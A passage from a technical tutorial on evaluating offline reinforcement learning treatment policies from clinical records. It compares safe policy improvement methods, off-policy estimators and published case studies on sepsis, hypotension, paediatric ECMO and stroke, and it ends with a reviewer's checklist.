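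Scholl and colleagues left HCPI and robust planning out of their 2022 comparison because earlier experiments had found them uncompetitive. Their ranking therefore doesn't show how HCPI would perform at a meaningful confidence level.

### What each method receives

The 2019 benchmark gave SPIBB the exact probabilities of π_b, which Basic RL and RaMDP do not use. This comparison is fair when the log comes from a known program, but it favours SPIBB when the log comes from doctors. In 2020, Simão and colleagues gave SPIBB an estimate of π_b instead and reported little loss of performance.

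In the 2022 comparison, every method was given the true rewards and had to estimate only the transition probabilities. DUIPI set its reward variance to zero in these tests, which would not be appropriate in a hospital, where outcomes such as a patient's recovery would also be uncertain.

The comparison also depends on whether safety tests are applied. RaMDP and robust planning each include a test that returns π_b if the new policy might be worse. These tests rejected every policy in the 2019 benchmark, so Laroche and colleagues reported the results without them. With its test, robust planning returned π_b for every log of fewer than 50,000 trajectories. The test therefore makes robust planning appear perfectly safe instead of very risky, but the method doesn't produce a useful policy either way.

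### What to report

Since a method that always returns π_b is perfectly safe, a comparison should also show how much each policy changes. One suitable measure is

share changed = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)|

averaged over the states that the new policy visits. A deferred state counts as 0. In the four-action state with N∧ = 20, the measure gives:

| Policy | Share of decisions changed | Change in true success rate |
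|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0% | 0 |
| Π_b-SPIBB | 46% | +4.6 points |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | 56% | +8.6 points |
| DPRL (always B) | 60% | +9.8 points |
| Basic RL (always C) | 96% | −20.2 points |

The share of decisions that differ from the behaviour policy's helps to distinguish a method that makes safe improvements from one that hardly changes anything. It can't replace the performance figures, since a large share may make performance better or worse.

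The rate of harm is the share of runs that return a policy worse than π_b. Sawarni and colleagues report it alongside the rate of improvement, so runs that return π_b itself count towards neither. The share of runs that lose more than the user's tolerance ζ directly estimates the δ in the safe policy improvement criterion. With 500 runs, a rate of 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

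The rate of harm measures how often a method falls below π_b, but not by how much. Two methods may both fall below it in 8% of runs, one by 0.01 and the other by 0.20. The CVaR distinguishes them, and the mean shows what the user gains in exchange for the risk. All three measures belong in the same table, for each dataset size and each quality of π_b.

Comparing a bad run with π_b's actual performance is much more informative than showing that it stays within the loss a theorem permits. Researchers sometimes use the permitted loss to defend bad runs. Engelen and colleagues did so in 2025 for all of theirs, but the permitted loss in their taxi task was about 2,895.

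The results would be easier to interpret with two simple controls, π_b itself and a policy that always takes the most common logged action. A method that can't beat the second may be doing little more than removing the randomness from π_b.

Results for SPIBB and DPRL should cover a range of N∧, including values at which the methods fail. Researchers can imitate a real user's position by choosing N∧ on one group of environments and testing it on another without further tuning.

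## Judging a policy from records alone

A hospital has one log and can't rerun its patients under a new policy, so it can't measure how a method's bad training runs perform, as researchers do in simulators. It could build a simulator from its records, as *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) does for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the simulator would have the same gaps as the records. The usual alternative is to run off-policy evaluation on patients held out from training and count how often the policy would have acted differently from the clinicians.

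### Two estimates from the same patients

Most off-policy evaluation builds on importance sampling or fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). Importance sampling, which HCPI uses, gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the candidate policy. FQE learns the candidate's action values one step at a time, so it can combine steps from different patients.

Suppose doctors first give each of 200 patients either fluids or a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), choosing each half the time. Half the patients recover immediately. The other 100 reach the four-action state, with the same counts as before. The candidate policy gives fluids first and then action B.

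| Logged treatment | Patients | Recoveries | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids, immediate recovery | 60 | 60 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| Fluids, then B | 16 | 6 | 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 |
| Fluids, then another action | 24 | 14 | 0 |
| Vasopressor, immediate recovery | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Vasopressor, then B | 24 | 18 | 0 |
| Vasopressor, then another action | 36 | 14 | 0 |

Importance sampling estimates the candidate's success rate as (60 × 2 + 6 × 5)/200 = 0.75. FQE works backwards from the last decision. B succeeded in 24 of 40 cases overall, so the four-action state has an estimated value of 0.60 under the candidate, and giving fluids first has an estimated value of (60 + 40 × 0.60)/100 = 0.84. Current practice achieved 152/200 = 0.76, so the candidate looks slightly worse under importance sampling and much better under FQE.

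The estimates differ because B succeeded in only 6 of 16 cases after fluids but in 18 of 24 after the vasopressor. If B works 60% of the time after either treatment, FQE is right, and about 6% of logs would have six or fewer successes in 16 cases. If fluids make B less effective, FQE is wrong because its state leaves out the first treatment. With 2,000 patients in the same proportions, the standard error of importance sampling would fall from 0.083 to 0.026, but FQE would still give 0.84.

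For longer treatments, FQE repeatedly fits Q̂ to the target

y = r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q̂(s′,a′)

for every logged step. There is no maximum in the target because the policy π is fixed. When states can be counted, the result equals the plug-in estimate, the policy's value in the estimated model, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, explain. With continuous states, FQE needs a regression model, which has to guess the values of actions that clinicians rarely took.

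Estimating the policy's value from the Q̂ that the learner maximised is much worse than using fitted Q evaluation (FQE), because the optimizer's curse has already inflated Q̂. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared the two methods on records of stroke patients over about 450 training runs. The learner's own estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE.

### When one patient decides the result

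A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes, but a few patients can still dominate it. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example it is 200²/(60 × 4 + 16 × 25) = 62.5 out of 200 patients.

Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, show how badly small samples can mislead. They evaluated sepsis policies on held-out intensive-care records, where survival scored +100 and death −100, and repeated the analysis over 50 random splits:

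| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| One of the three most common actions | 75.1 | 629 |
| Most common action | 74.1 | 64 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment had the highest estimate because that estimate typically depended on one or two patients, and about 86% of all patients survived. The paper calls 97.9 an average, but its reported quartiles are only possible if 97.9 is a median. The policies that stayed close to the clinicians had lower estimates based on far more patients.

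### What deferral does to the estimate

Deferral has the same advantage. Since deferred decisions leave the weights unchanged, a policy that acts rarely keeps most of the effective sample.

However, the difference to detect also shrinks. Suppose 5% of a ward's patients reach the four-action state, the policy always takes B there and defers elsewhere, and success rates are 0.52 under current practice and 0.60 under B. Over all patients, the gain is only 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. If the ward estimates the policy's total value and tests it against a known floor of 0.52, it needs about 50,000 patients to get a 95% lower bound above the floor, because chance variation among the deferred patients is large relative to the gain.

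Estimating the gain directly takes far fewer patients, about 6,900, because deferred patients then contribute exactly zero, with no noise. That is still a lot, but it corresponds to the 345 visits to the four-action state that the direct test needed earlier. A safe policy that changes very little can therefore be easy to evaluate even when there isn't enough evidence that it helps.

### Low blood pressure in intensive care

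In 2024, Sharma and colleagues tested DPRL on the records of intensive-care patients with hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. Each patient had at least seven readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg in the first 72 hours. The 16 possible actions combined four levels of fluids with four of vasopressors. The researchers used 500 patients' records for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

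With N∧ = 50 and a neighbourhood radius of r = 10, DPRL deferred to the behaviour policy in more than 95% of cases. It was the only method with a higher estimated value than the behaviour policy; the estimates for SPIBB, PQI and CQL were no higher. Later papers that cite DPRL have not repeated this test.

The researchers used a doubly robust estimate, which starts from FQE and uses importance weights to correct its errors. If a model's estimate of B's success rate in the four-action state is 0.70 but 60% of patients given B recover, the correction subtracts 0.10. The estimate is right on average if either the values or π_b's probabilities are right. The researchers had to estimate both from the records and expected both to be imperfect in parts of the state space.

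The evaluation patients had about 58 recorded decisions each, so if DPRL deferred as often for them as elsewhere, it acted on at most about three decisions per patient. This makes its estimate more credible than one for a policy that changes dozens of decisions. But the estimate was also bound to be close to the behaviour policy's, which a policy that always deferred would have matched. DPRL may therefore have scored higher than SPIBB, PQI and CQL partly because it changed so little.

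The threshold of 50 is also weaker than it sounds. In DPRL's theory, each patient counts at most once per neighbourhood, but the program counted every neighbouring time step. One patient can contribute dozens of similar hours, so 50 neighbours may come from only a few patients.

The result supports a closer look at the recommended changes, but it doesn't establish that they would help patients, because the doctors may have chosen their treatments for reasons the records don't contain.

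### Children on a heart-lung machine

Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues applied SPIBB's rule to an even smaller log in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026). ECMO is a heart-lung machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The log covered 78 children and totalled over 6,000 hours. Every hour, the policy could raise, lower or leave unchanged each of four controls, such as blood flow through the machine. The reward combined the child's physical stability with a score for brain injury.

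The method grouped similar hours into 100 clusters, counted how often clinicians took each action in a cluster, and kept their estimated probabilities for actions below the threshold. For comparison, the researchers trained one policy without the constraint and another that only imitated the clinicians. They combined estimated value and agreement with the clinicians into a Balance Score:

S = 2VA / (V + A)

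V is the policy's FQE value and A its agreement with clinicians, each rescaled so that the worst result among the evaluated policies becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. A policy's score therefore depends on which other policies it is compared with. The last two columns below show S recomputed from the reported averages, first for the five policies and then after adding an imaginary bad one with a value of −10 and 90% disagreement.

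| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement | Published S | S from averages | S with bad policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.18 | 68% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Constrained, N∧ = 5 | −3.04 | 20% | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Constrained, N∧ = 10 | −3.56 | 11% | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Constrained, N∧ = 15 | −3.56 | 9% | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.73 |

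The recomputed scores differ from the published ones, which take their best and worst values from individual controls and data splits. Adding a policy that nobody would use moves the top score from N∧ = 5 to N∧ = 15 and raises imitation's score from 0 to 0.73, even though the original policies are unchanged. The published scores of 0.65 and 0.63 are therefore no basis for choosing a threshold.

The score also treats agreement with clinicians as safety, so a policy scores better by copying a harmful habit than by correcting it. Disagreement is still worth reporting as a measure of how much the policy departs from what clinicians do. The 20% disagreement rate at N∧ = 5 appears to be an average over the four controls. If disagreements on different controls were independent, the policy would differ from the clinicians on at least one control in 59% of hours.

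FQE ran for only 10 updates, and each update carries rewards back by one hour, so the reported value at the start of treatment covers roughly the first ten hours. The records average 80 hours, and a brain injury on the second day has almost no effect on that value. The length of the records also depends on the outcome, because the researchers kept only the first 48 hours for children whose injury scores stayed normal but followed those with persistent or worsening injury to their last assessment.

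The paper reports no value for the clinicians' policy, so the gain of 1.28 over imitation doesn't show an improvement on current practice. The unconstrained policy's −0.18 is the least reliable figure, because FQE extrapolates most for a policy that usually chooses different actions from those in the log. Each training set has about 52 children, a cluster holds about 42 hours on average, and one child could supply all 15 observations that the strictest threshold requires. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues present the work as research and ask for prospective validation before any clinical use.

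### Intervals where the data run out

The ECMO study had to assign some value to actions that clinicians rarely took. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines how much choices about these values affect a ranking. It uses ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that other researchers built from intensive-care records. The environment has 713 states and 25 actions, which gives 17,825 state-action pairs. Only 2,238 of these are supported by the records, meaning that clinicians took that action in that state more than 20 times.

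The benchmark must use invented outcomes for unsupported actions. By default, an unsupported action has the average effect of the supported actions in the same state. Under an alternative rule, it leads to the patient's death. A policy that chooses treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.780 under the first rule and 0.008 under the second. The clinicians' policy has survival rates of 0.782 and 0.416.

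Alif and colleagues propose reporting both numbers as an interval. The death rule gives a lower bound whatever the rare actions do, since no outcome is worse than death. The averaging rule gives an upper bound if the rare actions are no better than the supported actions they replace. Without this assumption, the upper bound has to allow for every rare action leading to survival.

In the four-action state with a threshold of 20, C and D are unsupported, and the bounds are:

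| Policy | C and D always fail | C and D match the average of A and B | C and D always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.470 | 0.547 | 0.610 |
| Π_b-SPIBB | 0.516 | 0.593 | 0.656 |
| Always B | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

If C and D have no hidden benefit, "always B" beats the behaviour policy, 0.600 to 0.547. Without that assumption, the behaviour policy's value could be as high as 0.610, which would beat "always B". "Always B" stays ahead until the hidden benefit of C and D reaches 84% of its largest possible value (0.053/0.063 = 0.84). Alif and colleagues call this share the breakdown value and recommend reporting it with every claim that needs the assumption. The widest interval is rather too wide here because it ignores that C and D failed in 9 of their 14 logged uses.

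On ICU-Sepsis, few rankings hold without the assumption, and those that do mostly compare two policies that never take unsupported actions, so each has a single value. When at least one policy in a pair may take an unsupported action, the intervals show which policy is better in only 6.6% of pairs without the assumption and 46.3% with it. Half of the claims that need the assumption fail once the rare actions deliver 9% of their largest possible hidden benefit. In a separate set of 19 policies, none provably beats the clinicians without the assumption. Even the best policy restricted to supported actions reaches only 0.875, which is below the clinicians' upper bound of 0.892.

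The assumption that a rarely used treatment has no hidden benefit is hard to defend in a hospital. Doctors may use a treatment rarely because they reserve it for the patients who need it, in which case it does have a hidden benefit for those patients.

Comparing separate intervals also understates the evidence for methods with a fallback. In the table, Π_b-SPIBB's lower bound of 0.516 is below the behaviour policy's upper bound of 0.547, so its improvement doesn't count as proven. Yet it is better by 0.046 in every column, because both policies use C and D equally often and the uncertainty about them cancels. Petrik and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating both policies in the same model. A reviewer of a fallback method should likewise ask for bounds on the difference. In longer treatments the uncertainty cancels only partly, since the new policy may reach some states more often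 than the old one.

Alif and colleagues checked their intervals on a sepsis simulator with known dynamics. When they used the true probabilities for the supported actions, none of the 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong. Most were correct by construction, but 41,907 relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit. When they estimated the probabilities from simulated records, as a real benchmark must, 10.6% of settled comparisons were wrong. Strict 95% confidence sets removed these errors but covered 94% of the possible range and settled no comparisons.

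Leaving information out of the state caused even more errors. When the researchers hid whether patients had diabetes, 43.7% of the settled comparisons were wrong.

### What the doctors knew

No choice of estimator solves this problem. In the tablets and injections example, importance sampling, FQE and the doubly robust estimate all put the success rate of "always tablets" at 0.80, but the true rate is 0.60. The estimates are too high because the doctors gave tablets only to patients who could keep them down. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, accordingly treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic that does not test the assumptions they share.

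In intensive care, the records may omit something as simple as how ill a patient looks, an example from *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Deferring to the behaviour policy confines the resulting harm to the decisions that the learned policy changes, but those may be the decisions where doctors rely on such cues.

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong the missing influence would have to be. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the user sets a limit on that influence and gets a range of possible policy values. For "always B" in the four-action state, we know the success rate of the 40% who received B. If x is the unknown rate at which the other 60% would recover with B, the policy is worth

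0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60x

This exceeds current practice's 0.52 only if x is above 0.467. B is therefore better as long as the other patients would do no more than about 13 percentage points worse on it than those who got it. Clinicians can judge whether that is plausible. A cautious hospital would switch to B only if the low end of the plausible range is still better than current practice.

Rhee's stroke study shows that a standard sensitivity check can fail to detect a false gain. The study used records of 44,894 patients from a Korean registry to evaluate policies for drugs that prevent blood clots. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, with a penalty for early deterioration. FQE estimated a gain of 0.0101 over the doctors (p = 0.0002). The E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain the result away.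 It was 18.37, which is high enough to seem reassuring.

The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291) after Rhee subtracted from the reward a baseline predicted from each patient's condition on arrival. This step also dropped a separate penalty for death, so the two rewards are not fully comparable. A cleaner comparison used disability after one year in 35,744 patients and changed only the baseline, and the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

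Subtracting a prediction based only on the patient's initial condition from the reward lowers the value of any two fixed policies by the same amount, so it can't change the true difference between them. If the estimated difference disappears, either the original estimate reflected severity rather than a treatment effect, or retraining on the new reward produced a different policy. A reviewer can rule out the second explanation by keeping the policy fixed and running FQE with both rewards.

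### A checklist for the reviewer

1. Does the reward cover the outcomes that matter? In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), policies trained only to reduce pain chose actions associated with higher mortality. Adding survival to the reward led to policies associated with lower mortality.
2. Do the test patients come from a later period or another hospital? Zhao warns that random splits hide changes in practice. Nobody should have used these patients to choose N∧, the radius or the reward.
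3. Does the comparison include the clinicians' actual results on the same patients, and a policy that always takes the most common action?
4. Is there a confidence interval for the difference from current practice? The analysis should resample whole patients, because successive hours of one treatment depend on each other.
5. How many different patients support each recommended change, and what is the effective sample size? A count of hours is not enough.
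6. Does FQE run long enough for late outcomes to affect the value at the start?
7. Does the improvement survive pessimistic assumptions about rare actions and about what doctors knew but did not record?
8. Have clinicians reviewed each recommended change? They should see similar patients who did and did not receive the treatment, and explain why. If the explanation depends on something missing from the record, the policy should defer there until the hospital records it.
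9. Has the hospital run a silent trial, in which the program makes recommendations for current patients but no clinician sees them? This shows whether the data arrive in time and whether the policy defers as often as expected. Clinicians can also note their reasons at each decision point. A silent trial can't show that a change helps, because nobody carries it out. For B in the four-action state, a randomised trial with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would need about 600 patients per group.
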